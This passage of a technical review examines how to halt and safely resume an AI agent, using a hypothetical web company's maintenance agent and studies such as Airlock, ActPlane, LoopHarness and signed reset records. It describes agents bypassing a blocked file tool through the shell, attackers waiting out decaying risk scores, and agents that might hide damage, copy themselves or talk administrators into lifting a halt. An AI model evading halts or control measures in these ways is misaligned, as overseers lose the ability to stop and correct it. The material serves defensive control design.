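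To contact a website, the agent sends a request to the supervisor, which checks the destination against the policy and opens the connection itself if the policy allows it. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the supervisor replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved destinations. An agent that has taken over its entire virtual machine, including the operating system, therefore cannot change the policy or read the real credentials. If the halt record were in the supervisor's machine, the supervisor would enforce a halt by refusing every request.

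The operator can check the arrangement through attestation, in which the hardware certifies what software a virtual machine started with and that it is connected to the other one. Attestation does not rule out a later compromise of that software. The processor also does not protect stored data, so Airlock would still need either an epoch kept elsewhere or storage that detects rollback. Abdollahi and colleagues have prototyped such storage. Their prototype does not protect against a host that refuses to run the virtual machines, but this is mostly harmless for a kill switch, because an agent whose requests go unanswered is effectively halted.

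Airlock is also some way from being a product. No commercial processor was available with the Arm features it needs, so Abdollahi and colleagues checked its functions on an emulator and its speed on a development board. Airlock raised the average time on 12 agent tasks by a modest 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The team measured performance in experiments but argued for security by analyzing the design.

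Another machine is probably the sensible choice for the web company, which already needs one for the epoch and has little reason to suspect its hosting provider of helping the agent. Confidential virtual machines make more sense for an organisation that runs agents skilled at breaking out of software, as OpenAI was doing in July.

### The trouble with "the only path"

An agent with a general shell usually has more than one way to do something. The shell can start any program, and that program can open files and connections without going through the runtime. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that checks on tool calls cover only requests that pass through the runtime, so a compiled program started by an approved command can do what the check would have refused. NVIDIA's security testers also consider such checks insufficient, because the application can't monitor what happens once a subprocess takes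 over.

*Ring-0 by Default* shows how readily an agent can get around a restriction on one tool by using another, even with no attacker involved. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder. When the task required such a write, the agent made it through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it.

The objection holds for checks on individual tools, but a check can also sit below the shell, where operating-system controls apply to every process in a sandbox, however it started. Another approach is to remove the routes that bypass the check. *Kairos* (2026) calls this confinement, meaning that every effect of the agent has to reach a monitor outside it. The monitor observes only what crosses the boundary, though, and *Kairos* counts temporary files inside the agent's environment as part of the agent, so the monitor doesn't observe changes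 to them.

The maintenance agent works on the server it runs on. Deleting a customer's files there sends nothing over the network, so a monitor on another machine would miss it. Either the server's operating system has to check file access, or the files have to be kept somewhere else, as in Airlock, where every request to the disk passes through the supervisor.

Payments are easier to confine. The blockchain network rejects any transfer from the wallet that lacks a valid signature, so if the key has only ever existed inside the signing service, every payment has to go through that service. But if the key was once on the agent's server, the agent may have kept a copy. The company would then have to move the money to a new wallet before it could rely on the service as the only path for payments.

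An agent's work can also continue after a halt through services it is allowed to use. Suppose the maintenance agent may use a code-hosting site that also runs scheduled jobs. It could schedule a job there on Monday, and the job would still run after a halt on Tuesday, on a computer that the company's enforcement points do not cover. Airlock excludes the misuse of authorised services from its guarantees. "The only path" is therefore best treated as a claim about one kind of action at a time, such as payments from this wallet, rather than about everything an agent might cause.

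### Reach and willingness

Whether an agent can interfere with its switch is a separate question from whether it is willing to be stopped. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people halt and correct it. Some look for incentives that would make an agent corrigible, such as by making it uncertain enough about what people want that it defers to a person who moves to switch it off. Dobrin and Chmiel say their kernel provides corrigibility through the way the system is deployed, whatever the agent's incentives. That stretches the term, because an agent that cannot reach its switch may be just as opposed to being stopped as before.

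A model that normally stops when told to may still clear its own halt record if it follows injected instructions, so even a cooperative model should not have write access to that record. If a model resists being stopped, it can do little about an enforcement point that it can neither write to nor avoid.

The agent's willingness to be halted still matters because it can resist without touching the switch. It could hide the damage so that nobody triggers a halt, or copy itself to a machine that the company doesn't know about. It could also persuade an authorized administrator that the halt was a mistake and should be lifted.

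## When a halt may be lifted, and by whom

Once the maintenance agent's halt record is on a machine the agent can't reach, the agent stays stopped until something else changes the record. That could be a timer, a program that tests whether the fault is gone, or a person. An agent with no access to its switch can still wait for a timer to run out, and it may be able to persuade a person to lift the halt.

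### How a stop can end

A timed suspension ends at a set time. It makes sense when the reason for stopping also ends at a known time, such as a database upgrade during which the agent should stay off the server.

In software, a circuit breaker cuts off calls to a service after repeated failures. After a wait, it lets one trial call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. This works well for outages. Dobrin and Chmiel use one in the library through which an agent contacts their kernel, where it only has to check whether the kernel is answering. But a circuit breaker is a poor way to decide when to restart an agent that has misbehaved. If the web company put one on its wallet, the trial call would be a real payment. That payment would go through even if the recipient were a fraudster, and the breaker would then allow more payments.

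A latched halt stays in force until someone with authority lifts it, which is called a reset. Neither the passage of time nor a successful trial ends it. An agent can also pause when a time-limited permission lapses and resume when it gets a new one, but such a pause doesn't mean anyone thought the agent had gone wrong.

*enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening the gateways of personal AI assistants, builds this difference into its session states. A session can move back and forth between running and paused, but it can't leave the stopped state. If an operator stops the session while an action is waiting for approval, the action fails, and a colleague who clicks "allow" a minute later can't release it. The stop is final only for that session, and presumably someone can open a new one. Keeping the agent itself stopped requires storing the latch in the halt record.

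### The reset rule for machinery

The international standard for emergency stops on machines, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires a stop to remain in force until a person deliberately resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may work on the stopped operations. The reset itself must not start the machine. The previous edition, ISO (2006), introduced the manual reset and a mechanical latch.

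The maintenance agent's reset needs to be separate from its start, because if lifting the halt also started the agent, its scheduler would send any overdue payments before anyone had checked them. Adding a third value, "ready", to the halt record can prevent this. The reset changes "halted" to "ready", and a separate command changes "ready" to "clear". The enforcement points allow actions only when the record reads "clear", so the agent still can't act if a supervisor restarts the runtime between the two steps.

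The standard also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button, according to a clause quoted in *Intended resetting*, a guide from IDEC, which manufactures emergency-stop switches. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* says people may reset the stop only at the device where someone triggered it, not from a central control room. An agent has no physical button to reset, but the web company can require whoever lifts the halt to examine the server and the payment log, not just a status page.

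IDEC notes that the standard doesn't require protection against an unintended reset, and suggests switches that several workers can each lock with their own padlock, so that nobody can reset the machine while one of them is still inside. The same idea would suit a halt that several people rely on. While the administrator restores files and the bookkeeper checks payments, each could place a hold on the record, and the agent would stay halted until both had removed their holds.

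Stopping is deliberately much easier than resetting. ISO requires that one person can trigger the emergency stop with a single action, without having to weigh the consequences first. The web company could likewise let any employee halt the agent but only a few people reset it.

### Why waiting proves little

A factory press can't take advantage of a stop that ends by itself. An attacker who feeds instructions to an agent can, by doing nothing suspicious until the stop is over. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, analyse this problem for agents that work through tasks in repeated rounds without supervision. Their system, LoopHarness, surrounds the agent's loop with controls that keep evidence of an attack from one round to the next. After each round it updates a single number, the retained risk Ξ:

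```
Ξ_i = max(r_i, γ_i × Ξ_{i−1})
```

Here r_i is the strongest evidence of an attack in round i, and Ξ_{i−1} is the risk retained from the round before. The factor γ_i, which is at most 1, sets how much of the old risk carries over. LoopHarness blocks certain risky actions while Ξ is at or above a threshold, and it halts the agent if Ξ reaches a higher limit.

Suppose γ is always 0.8, the threshold for payments is 0.3, and an incident pushes Ξ to 0.9. If nothing suspicious follows, Ξ falls to 0.72, 0.576, 0.461, 0.369 and then 0.295, so payments reopen after five quiet rounds. In general, a risk that starts at ρ falls below a threshold θ after k quiet rounds, where

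```
k = ⌊ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ)⌋ + 1
```

The wait given by this formula does not depend on how long the agent runs. The attacker has to wait only five rounds, whether the agent runs for twenty or a million. Slower decay doesn't help much. With γ at 0.99, the wait is 110 rounds, which is under two hours for an agent that completes one round a minute.

LoopHarness therefore fixes γ permanently at 1 once it detects a structural violation, and from then on Ξ can rise but never fall. A structural violation is a breach of one of the loop's own rules that a program can recognise without a model's judgement, such as rejected work that comes back without new authorisation, a forged origin for a task, or tampering with the agent's stored memory.

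A high risk score alone does not have this effect, so weaker evidence still fades. Uncertain judgments from the model that checks the agent's work don't enter Ξ, because otherwise one ambiguous task could restrict the agent for the rest of its run. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who avoids breaking any of the listed rules can therefore still wait out the decay.

### How well LoopHarness worked

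Wu and colleagues tested the retention rule. They planted evidence worth 0.8 in each run, with a threshold of 0.5 and γ at 0.7, so by the formula the gate should reopen after two quiet rounds. With decay, the attack succeeded in none of 200 runs after one quiet round and in 97.0% after two. With the latch, it never succeeded, even after four quiet rounds. The software follows the formula, but because the team supplied the evidence, the test doesn't measure how often LoopHarness would notice a real attack.

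The main evaluation used 1,000 attack runs built from benchmark tasks and covered five kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded in 88.4–97.6% of runs against the baseline systems and in 0.1% against LoopHarness. In matching runs without an attack, LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the target tasks.

The comparison somewhat favors LoopHarness because each kind of attack breaks a rule that one of its components enforces. In most cases, the breach shows up only in records from earlier rounds, which the baselines don't use. On a held-out set of more conventional attacks, a baseline with ordinary safeguards let 6.2% through over 20 rounds, while LoopHarness let none through. Every run took place in a simulator, with one random seed and one choice of models.

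Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most B + m − 1 + m/δ, however long the agent runs. B is the number of suspect irreversible actions that triggers a forced halt, and m is the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one round. δ is the lowest probability that the system's checks catch a round containing an unauthorised action that got past the rules. With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 8. The bound does not depend on the latch, which is there to stop an attacker from gaining anything by waiting.

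The bound rests on strong assumptions. Every irreversible action has to pass through one gate, which is hard to arrange for an agent with a shell, and no restart may lower the count of suspect actions. The probability δ has to stay above zero against every possible attack, which no finite set of tests can establish. Wu and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot forge the system's secret key, change its code or reach the human operator. Because of that last assumption, the bound does not cover an agent that talks an administrator into lifting the halt.

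The tested version of LoopHarness has no reset, so no administrator could have cleared the latch. In one test, the attacker's only aim was to trigger the latch. None of the LoopHarness runs completed all their tasks, compared with 90.7–100% of baseline runs. A forced halt alerts the operator, but LoopHarness recorded none in these runs, so the agent would presumably have stayed blocked without anyone knowing. Wu and colleagues conclude that a latch needs an explicit, authenticated reset limited to a stated scope.

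### A signed decision to resume

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes such a procedure, which uses a three-part record called the Accountability Proof Block. The halted system supplies the evidence, which consists of hashes (digital fingerprints) of its approved configuration and activity log, an estimate of how far its behavior has drifted, the time, the cause of the halt and a unique event number. A person supplies the decision, with their name, reasons and the decision's scope. They can allow one resumption within that scope, refuse it, or approve a new baseline for the agent. The third part is the person's digital signature over the evidence and the decision together.

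The system doesn't hold anybody's private key, so it can't approve its own return. Any later change to the evidence or the decision invalidates the signature. A verifier accepts the block only if all of these hold:

1. The signature matches the public key registered for the person named.
2. That person is in the register.
3. Nobody had revoked their authority by the time of the event.
4. The evidence is recent enough.
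5. The verifier has not already accepted a block with the same event number.

The verifier must check event numbers to prevent an approval from being reused. Fernandez submitted one valid block 1,000 times within the permitted period, and a verifier without this check accepted it every time. With the check, only the first submission succeeded. As Fernandez describes it, the list of used numbers is part of the verifier's current session, so the web company would have to store it as carefully as the halt record. Otherwise, a restart could make a recent approval usable again.

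In the tests, "recent enough" meant within 300 seconds of the time recorded in the evidence. Five minutes is hardly enough to find out why an agent was deleting files, so the company would have to capture fresh evidence at the end of its investigation and have someone sign that evidence.

None of the five checks compares the block with the halt it is meant to lift. Suppose a colleague is signing a reset for the halt at epoch 7 when the administrator finds a second problem and triggers the switch again, raising the epoch to 8. The colleague's signature is valid, but it shouldn't lift the second halt. The evidence should therefore include the halt epoch, and the switch should accept a block only for the current epoch. The evidence also has to come from logs that the agent can't write to, because a signature doesn't show that a log is accurate.

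Fernandez's tests mostly cover the cryptography and the bookkeeping. The verifier caught all 200 attempts with each of nine methods of altering, forging or reusing a block. In ten simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, all 3,812 halts ended in either automatic recovery or a signed block. That total is the sum of the counts for the ten runs; the abstract writes it as "3.812", with a full stop as the thousands separator.

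Automatic recovery ended 2,012 of these halts, so they were not latched in the sense used here. The other 1,800 led to signed blocks, but a program made the decisions, with no person involved, by comparing the drift estimate with fixed thresholds. At the default settings, it approved all 1,800. With stricter settings, it approved 1,037, refused 727 and called for a new baseline in 36.

### Requiring several signatures

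A stricter version of the block requires k of the n registered people to sign the same evidence and decision, and the verifier counts each person only once. With k = 2, Fernandez reports 0 false acceptances in 2,000 attempts to pass with a single key. These appear to be 1,000 blocks with one genuine and one forged signature, and 1,000 in which the same person signed twice. A forger would have had to break a standard signature scheme, so the test mainly checks the code for mistakes.

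This version's definition omits the check that the evidence is recent. That gives the signers time to act, but it also leaves old, unused blocks valid, which is another reason to tie each block to an epoch.

A k-of-n rule withstands the theft of k − 1 keys and the loss of n − k. Two of three would probably suit the web company, because a thief with one key couldn't restart the agent and losing one key wouldn't keep it stopped forever. Fernandez suggests a majority of ⌈n/2⌉ + 1, but for three keyholders this requires all three signatures, so losing one key would block every reset.

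### Stolen keys, careless approval and false alarms

The basic designs don't protect against a stolen key. Fernandez says a single-signature block can't handle that case. Dobrin and Chmiel's log can reveal misuse of the operator's key but not prevent it. They plan to require several signers but have not built this. Several signers help only if their keys are kept separate, because two keys on one laptop, or on the server where the agent has a shell, are about as easy to steal as one.

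Fernandez requires a signed decision for any change to the register of signers, including the replacement of a key. A company whose only signer loses the key therefore cannot authorize a new one. If the company keeps a way to bypass this procedure, an attacker could use it to bypass the halt. It is better to register a spare signer from the start.

A genuine signature shows who approved a reset, but not whether they looked into it. Fernandez acknowledges this and describes the block as a means of accountability, not access control. A second signature may add little if each signer assumes the other has checked. The people most eager to restart the maintenance agent will probably be those waiting for its work, and the agent may give them a plausible account of what went wrong. The company could have the two signers examine different things, such as the server's logs and the payments, and refuse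 any reset that doesn't name a cause. A program made the decisions in Fernandez's tests, so the tests don't show how often people would approve without reading.

A latch also turns a false alarm into a lasting loss of work. Attackers can exploit it to stop a company's agents by triggering a single detectable violation. Some legal orders limit this kind of damage by expiring. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator act by its own order for up to sixty days when going to court is impracticable. But an agent may resume on its own when its halt expires, whereas a plant restarts only if the people who run it decide to start it.

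The web company can get much of the same benefit by putting the time limit on the decision instead of the halt. If nobody has reviewed the halt within four hours, say, the switch alerts a second person, and the agent stays stopped. This works only if somebody is available to respond, and Wu and colleagues warn against deploying a system like theirs without staff to receive its alerts.

### Returning to service in stages

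Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. A halt doesn't have to be lifted all at once. In a precedent from June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the bypass.

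*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide for intervention in stages, from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to terminating it. An agent can return to service through similar stages in reverse. LoopHarness already lowers an agent's privileges in steps as Ξ rises, down to read-only access, so a signed clearance could raise them again one step at a time.

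For the maintenance agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company establishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Nothing | Who has authority to lift the halt, and why the agent deleted the files |
| Read-only | Read logs and propose updates | A fix is in place, and no overdue jobs or faulty saved plans remain |
| Supervised patching | Install an update after a person approves it | On a test server, the agent correctly handles the task that went wrong |
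| Limited payments | Pay known suppliers up to a small daily limit | The agent's list of payments matches the invoices |
| Normal service | Everything it could do before | A review of its actions since the restart finds no new violation |

Each move to a new stage gets its own signed decision, with the stage named in its scope. In Fernandez's implementation the scope is free text, so the company would have to define a fixed set of values that its enforcement points can act on.

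Time spent in a stage is weak evidence, for the same reason that five quiet rounds are. An agent under an attacker's influence can install updates without error for a week if the attacker's target is the payments. Repeating the task that went wrong gives stronger evidence, because it tests the fix. If the agent breaks a rule at any stage, the switch halts it completely and raises the epoch, which also invalidates any approvals people have already signed for later stages.

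## Carrying a halt from one domain to another

A halt record has no effect on an enforcement point that doesn't read it. If the maintenance agent starts deleting customers' files, the operating system on its server can detect and refuse the deletions. But it doesn't control the signing service that holds the wallet key, so payments continue until something carries the halt to that service.

### The maintenance agent's domains

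The enforcement point sets the limits of each domain, and the maintenance agent acts in at least five. One is system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a connection.

| Domain | Enforcement point | How it identifies the agent | What continues if only this domain halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls | The server's operating system | User account or process | Jobs on other machines, and anything that uses a copied credential |
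| Network | A firewall or proxy outside the server | Network address | File deletions and other work on the server itself |
| Model access | A gateway between the runtime and the model | Access key | Scheduled shell jobs and the half-finished migration |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider's access control | Token or account | Work on the server, and payments |
| Wallet | The signing service | The key it signs with | Everything except new payments |

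The domains overlap. A payment request from the server involves a system call, then network traffic, and then a request to the signing service, and it can be refused at any of these three points. A request made from another machine with a copy of the cloud token may be subject only to the provider's access control.

Each of the five domains identifies the agent differently, so the switch has to translate "maintenance agent" into an account, an address, two credentials and a wallet key. It does this using the list of credentials and accounts in the halt record. This works best if the agent shares none of them. If the agent used the administrator's cloud login, halting it there would also lock out the person trying to repair the damage.

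The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on running autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of people and other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may take more than stopping the agent's process. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

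These two cuts would stop the maintenance agent from planning anything new and from reaching the cloud account or the signing service from its server. But a deletion script already running on the server would continue, and so would a job the agent had started inside the cloud account.

Cutting an agent's network access does not always cut off its model. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no external network and its model is hosted locally. Cutting the network would do nothing there, so the company would need a separate way to cut off the model.

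Cutting the network can also stop a halt from reaching the other domains, so the switch should contact them from its own machine and not through the agent's server. Each enforcement point needs a fixed response for when it loses contact with the switch.

### From a forbidden operation to a halt

The operating system can detect a violation whichever program commits it. *ActPlane* does this with eBPF, a facility for running small checking programs inside the Linux kernel. A privileged process loads the checks and the rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add restrictions on itself, but it can't weaken the rules already there. In *ActPlane*'s rule language, the web company could protect its customers' files like this:

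```
source AGENT = exec "maintenance-agent"
rule keep-customer-files:
  block unlink "/srv/customers/**" if AGENT
  because "Customer files must not be deleted."
```

ActPlane attaches a label to the agent's process, and every process the agent starts inherits it. Suppose the agent writes and runs a clean-up script that tries to delete a customer's file. When the script calls `unlink`, the system call for deleting a file, the kernel finds the label and the matching path and returns an error without deleting the file. The agent then receives the explanation that follows "because".

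With `kill` instead of `block`, the kernel carries out the operation and then ends the process that requested it. The customer's file would be gone, but that process could not delete others. `block` is therefore better when a single operation does the harm, and `kill` is better when a process's behavior is reason not to let it try again.

Labels also pass through files. If a process reads a file of passwords, it picks up that file's label, and a rule can then block the process from connecting to an outside address, even though neither the reading nor the connection alone would have broken a rule.

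`block` refuses one operation and `kill` ends one process, but neither halts the agent, because the runtime keeps going and can try something else. In ActPlane's tests, agents complied after 31.4% of the violations it detected when it refused without an explanation, and after 97.7% when it explained the refusal.

Those tests used 190 recorded runs of coding agents, of which 114 contained a violation. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and 94.7% after one revision of the rules that had missed some. Three systems that check prompts or tool calls detected 34–40%, and they missed nearly every violation hidden behind a harmless-looking file. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 runs that broke no rule. Such a false alarm blocks one command, but it would be much more disruptive if every detection stopped the agent in all its domains. The company therefore has to decide which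 violations justify a halt across domains.

The rule above also would not stop some kinds of damage. It covers deletion, so it would not match a script that emptied the customers' files without deleting them. ActPlane's rules apply to the agent's process tree, and a job that the agent hands to the operating system's scheduler may start outside that tree. ActPlane offers no protection if the agent gains the right to change eBPF programs, which is a real possibility for an agent that installs packages as an administrator.

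A detection can lead to a halt only if some program reports it outside the server. ActPlane's kernel component passes each match to an ordinary program, which writes the explanation to a file for the agent. The web company could add a small program that reports serious matches to the switch on the other machine. The switch would then raise the epoch to 7 and write "halted, epoch 7".

The forwarding program has to run under an account that the agent can't use. The program's credential should allow it to halt this agent but not to lift a halt, so that an agent that steals the credential can use it only to halt itself. The agent might also try to end the program, so the program should contact the switch every few seconds, and the switch should treat a long gap in contact as a violation.

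### Four ways to deliver the halt

The simplest way to apply a halt is for every enforcement point to check the shared record before each action. When the agent requests a payment, the signing service queries the switch's machine, receives "halted, epoch 7" and refuses. The halt takes effect at the next action, with a delay of about one query. If the network fails, the query fails too, and a fail-closed signing service refuses all of the agent's payments until the connection returns.

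Querying the halt record over the network before each action suits payments, which are infrequent and can wait a fraction of a second, but it is too slow for system calls. In *ActPlane*'s measurements, opening a file normally took a median of 0.58 microseconds. Adding a half-millisecond network query would make opening a file more than 800 times slower. The operating system therefore needs a local copy of the record, which can go out of date. A cloud provider is also unlikely to check a customer's halt record before every request.

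The switch can also push the halt to each enforcement point instead of waiting to be queried. The OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, publishes a framework for such messages called Shared Signals. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines event types, including session revocation. A service first sets up a stream with the system that will send it events. When that system revokes a person's session, it sends the service a signed message identifying the person and the event. The service verifies the signature, acknowledges the message and can then end the session.

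The web company's switch could send such an event to every service that accepts them and has an active session for the agent. Services can react within seconds and don't have to query anything before each action. But revoking a session, like killing a process, happens only once. An agent that still has its login credentials can open a new session, so the company has to disable the credentials too. The acknowledgement also shows only that the service received a valid message, not that the session has ended.

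A halt sent only as a pushed message fails open, because the service keeps accepting the agent's requests if the network fails and the message doesn't arrive. The sender can retry if it gets no acknowledgement, but until a message gets through, the service can't tell whether a halt was lost or never sent.

Leases solve this problem by requiring an agent to receive permission to keep running, so a halt doesn't have to reach it. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. The server guaranteed that each computer's copy would stay valid for a fixed time. To change a file sooner, the server requested approval from every computer with a copy. If one of them had crashed, the server waited for that computer's lease to expire and could then safely change the file without a reply.

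For the wallet, the switch could grant the signing service a ten-second lease to sign the maintenance agent's payments, and the service would request a new one every three seconds. The switch checks the halt record before each grant and refuses if the record is set to "halted". The signing service checks that its lease is still valid before each payment. If the switch granted a lease just before the halt, payments can continue for almost ten more seconds. If the network fails, the lease also expires within ten seconds, whether or not anyone has triggered a halt. The drawback is that any outage of more than a few seconds also stops a healthy agent.

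A lease is a duration, so the two machines don't have to agree on the time of day, but their clocks have to run at nearly the same speed. The signing service should count the ten seconds from when it sent its request, since the answer may arrive late. Its clock also has to keep counting while its machine is suspended. Otherwise, if the machine were suspended three seconds into a lease and woken the next day, the lease would still appear to have seven seconds left.

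A lease or a shared record shows whether the agent may act now, but neither cancels approvals granted before the halt. Suppose the bookkeeper approved a supplier's payment on Tuesday morning, at epoch 6, and the request was still in a queue when the agent was halted that afternoon. On Thursday the administrator lifts the halt, which raises the epoch to 8. The record now reads "clear" and the signing service has a valid lease, so Tuesday's payment would go through, even if the agent had tampered with the invoice. To prevent this, each approval can carry the epoch in which it was granted, and the signing service can refuse any approval from an earlier epoch. Raising the epoch then cancels every outstanding approval without anyone having to find them.

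*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a similar scheme, with a policy version in place of the web company's halt epoch. An agent can only propose a payment. A separate program checks the proposal against the institution's rules and, if it passes, issues a signed token. The token is valid only for that exact payment, agent, payment route and policy version, and it has an expiry time and a single-use number. The component that makes the payment verifies the token again, so nobody can change the recipient after approval. A halt epoch could be another field in the token.

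Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 36 scripted attacks, nine kinds in each of four areas of finance. One kind relied on an outdated policy. The prototype accepted none of the 36, while a version that ran common checks in the agent's own software, without tokens or policy versions, accepted 20. Both accepted all eight legitimate payments. Gong and colleagues note that perfect scores are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or absent. No language model took part, so the results show that the checks work as designed, but not how an agent might get around them.

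A domain can miss a halt even when approvals are tied to an epoch. If the network fails before the signing service receives epoch 7, the service will keep accepting approvals from epoch 6 until they expire. Gong and colleagues require a system that can't verify its current state to refuse the action, or to pass it to a person and record the handoff. They also want organisations to plan any manual fallback before an outage, so that staff don't improvise a way around the controls.

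The web company could include the current epoch in each lease. A signing service that lost contact with the switch could then sign with an outdated epoch for at most ten seconds before its lease expired.

### How long the halt takes

If the switch contacts all the domains at once, the worst-case delay is the detection time plus the delay of the slowest domain:

```
T = D + max(d_1, d_2, ..., d_n)
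```

D runs from the first forbidden action until the switch has written the halt record. Each d_i starts when D ends and runs until domain i refuses everything the agent attempts. If the domains passed the halt along a chain, their delays would add up, so it is better for each domain to get the halt directly from the switch.

Suppose detection takes 1 second and the slowest domain is the wallet, with its 10-second lease. The signing service gives the agent a spending allowance of $10 a second, with none saved up. T is then 11 seconds, so the agent can spend at most $110 after the first forbidden action. A payment counts as spent when the service signs it, because recalling a signed blockchain transaction is a separate problem.

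The condition that none is saved up is important. Many spending limits let an unused allowance accumulate. If the agent could save an hour's worth, another $36,000 could leave within those 11 seconds. In general, the most that can leave is

```
S + r × T
```

where S is the saved allowance and r the rate at which new allowance arrives. A faster halt reduces T but has no effect on S, so the company has to cap the savings in advance.

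The slowest domain may be one that the company doesn't run. If the agent's cloud token lasts an hour and the company waits for it to expire, the token works as a one-hour lease. T for the whole agent is then 3,601 seconds, even though payments stop after 11. According to Turner, the NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetimes for credentials, and suggests using a proxy to keep them from the agent altogether, as Airlock does. With a proxy, the company could put the cloud account on the same ten-second lease as the wallet.

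Detecting a problem will often take longer than delivering the halt. A rule in the kernel is fast. In one measurement, ActPlane reported a forbidden program start after a median of 176 microseconds, including the program's launch time. But people have to interpret many of the signs that an agent has gone wrong. On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began to review the agent's activity within minutes, which is quick for people. If the web company took five minutes to decide on a halt, the maintenance agent could spend $3,100 instead of $110.

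According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the maintenance agent kept running for those 30 minutes, and for ten seconds more under its lease, it could spend $18,100. Shortening the lease to one second would save only $90 of that, so the company would do better to work on detection. The formula gives no limit for a violation that nobody detects.

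The administrator also needs to know when the halt is complete. Gulf News warns that people can mistake a quiet dashboard for a sign that a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The switch's display should therefore show, for each domain, either confirmation that it has stopped or the time left on its lease.

### Leases on a supercomputer

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that uses leases to control the jobs agents start on supercomputers. The system extends *enclawed*, the framework in which a stopped session can't resume, and Metere works for the company behind it. A single command on a supercomputer can commit thousands of machine-hours. None of the 23 existing systems Metere surveyed supervises a job after it starts.

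Such a job consists of many processes, known as ranks, spread over many machines. Each machine has a hardware device that holds a signing key and reports its own condition as clean or dirty. The machine regularly sends these signed reports, or heartbeats, to a group of coordinators, which grant a short lease for each clean heartbeat. They accept each heartbeat only once, so an attacker can't replay an old one to get another lease. Several coordinators must approve each lease. A group of 3f + 1 coordinators can tolerate f members that crash or send false messages.

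A supervisor program around each rank pauses the rank when the lease lapses and resumes it when a new lease arrives. It kills the rank if the coordinators evict the machine, the device reports tampering, or too few coordinators remain for the system to operate.

Suppose a network fault separates a machine from its coordinators. Nobody renews the machine's leases, so its ranks pause. When the fault clears, the machine sends a clean heartbeat and receives a new lease, and its ranks resume without anyone's approval.

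This is a pause, not a latched halt, because the supervisor acted only on a missing renewal and there is no record that the job must stay stopped. A paused process also keeps its memory, so it continues where it left off, with any faulty plan or corrupted data still in place. That is convenient after an outage, because killing the job could lose days of calculation. But if the same mechanism paused a maintenance agent that was deleting files, the deletions would resume as soon as the network recovered.

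Eviction is the permanent part of Metere's design. The coordinators record it in a shared ledger, and an evicted identity can never rejoin. Eviction is stricter than a latched halt because nobody can lift it. A new identity can join only with an administrator's approval.

Metere reports that the system failed closed in all twelve live attacks on supervised ranks, some of which involved colluding coordinators. Supervision added about three seconds to the start of a simulation with 16 ranks and didn't slow its calculations. In a separate test of the check on launch commands, 16 agents followed planted instructions and tried 24 times to start jobs. The check refused all 24 attempts and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. These are the developer's own results, and Metere notes that a lease limits who may act but not what they compute.

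Metere's supervisor runs under the user's own account, which makes it easy to install on a supercomputer that the user doesn't administer. The web company should not copy that choice, because on Linux any process can normally resume a paused process under the same account, so a script left behind by the agent could resume the others. The supervisor and the processes it pauses need different accounts from anything the agent can still run.

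The company also has to connect its leases to the halt record, as in the wallet example, so that payments resume automatically after an outage but not after a halt.

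## Freezing blockchain transfers

When a halt reaches the signing service, the service stops signing the maintenance agent's payments. But it can't take back a payment it signed a minute earlier, and a permission it signed in March may still let somebody else take money from the wallet. Whether the company can still stop a transfer depends on how far it has got.

### The stages of a transfer

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions. Suppose the web company's wallet is an ordinary Ethereum account, controlled by a single private key. A payment from it goes through five stages:

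1. **Proposal.** The agent asks the signing service to pay a supplier. The service can still refuse.
2. **Signature.** The service signs the transfer with the wallet's key. The signed transfer is just a piece of data, and anyone with a copy can send it to the network.
3. **Broadcast.** Somebody sends it to the network, where it waits, usually in public view, for a validator to put it in a block.
4. **Inclusion.** A validator puts it in a block, and the money moves.
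5. **Finality.** The block becomes permanent. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, notes that nobody can roll back a finalised transaction without violating the assumptions on which the network's agreement rests.

After a payment is signed but before it is included in a block, the company can try to cancel it. Each transaction from an Ethereum account has a number, and the network accepts each number only once. The company can therefore sign a harmless transaction with the same number and offer validators a higher fee for it. Whichever transaction enters a block first invalidates the other.

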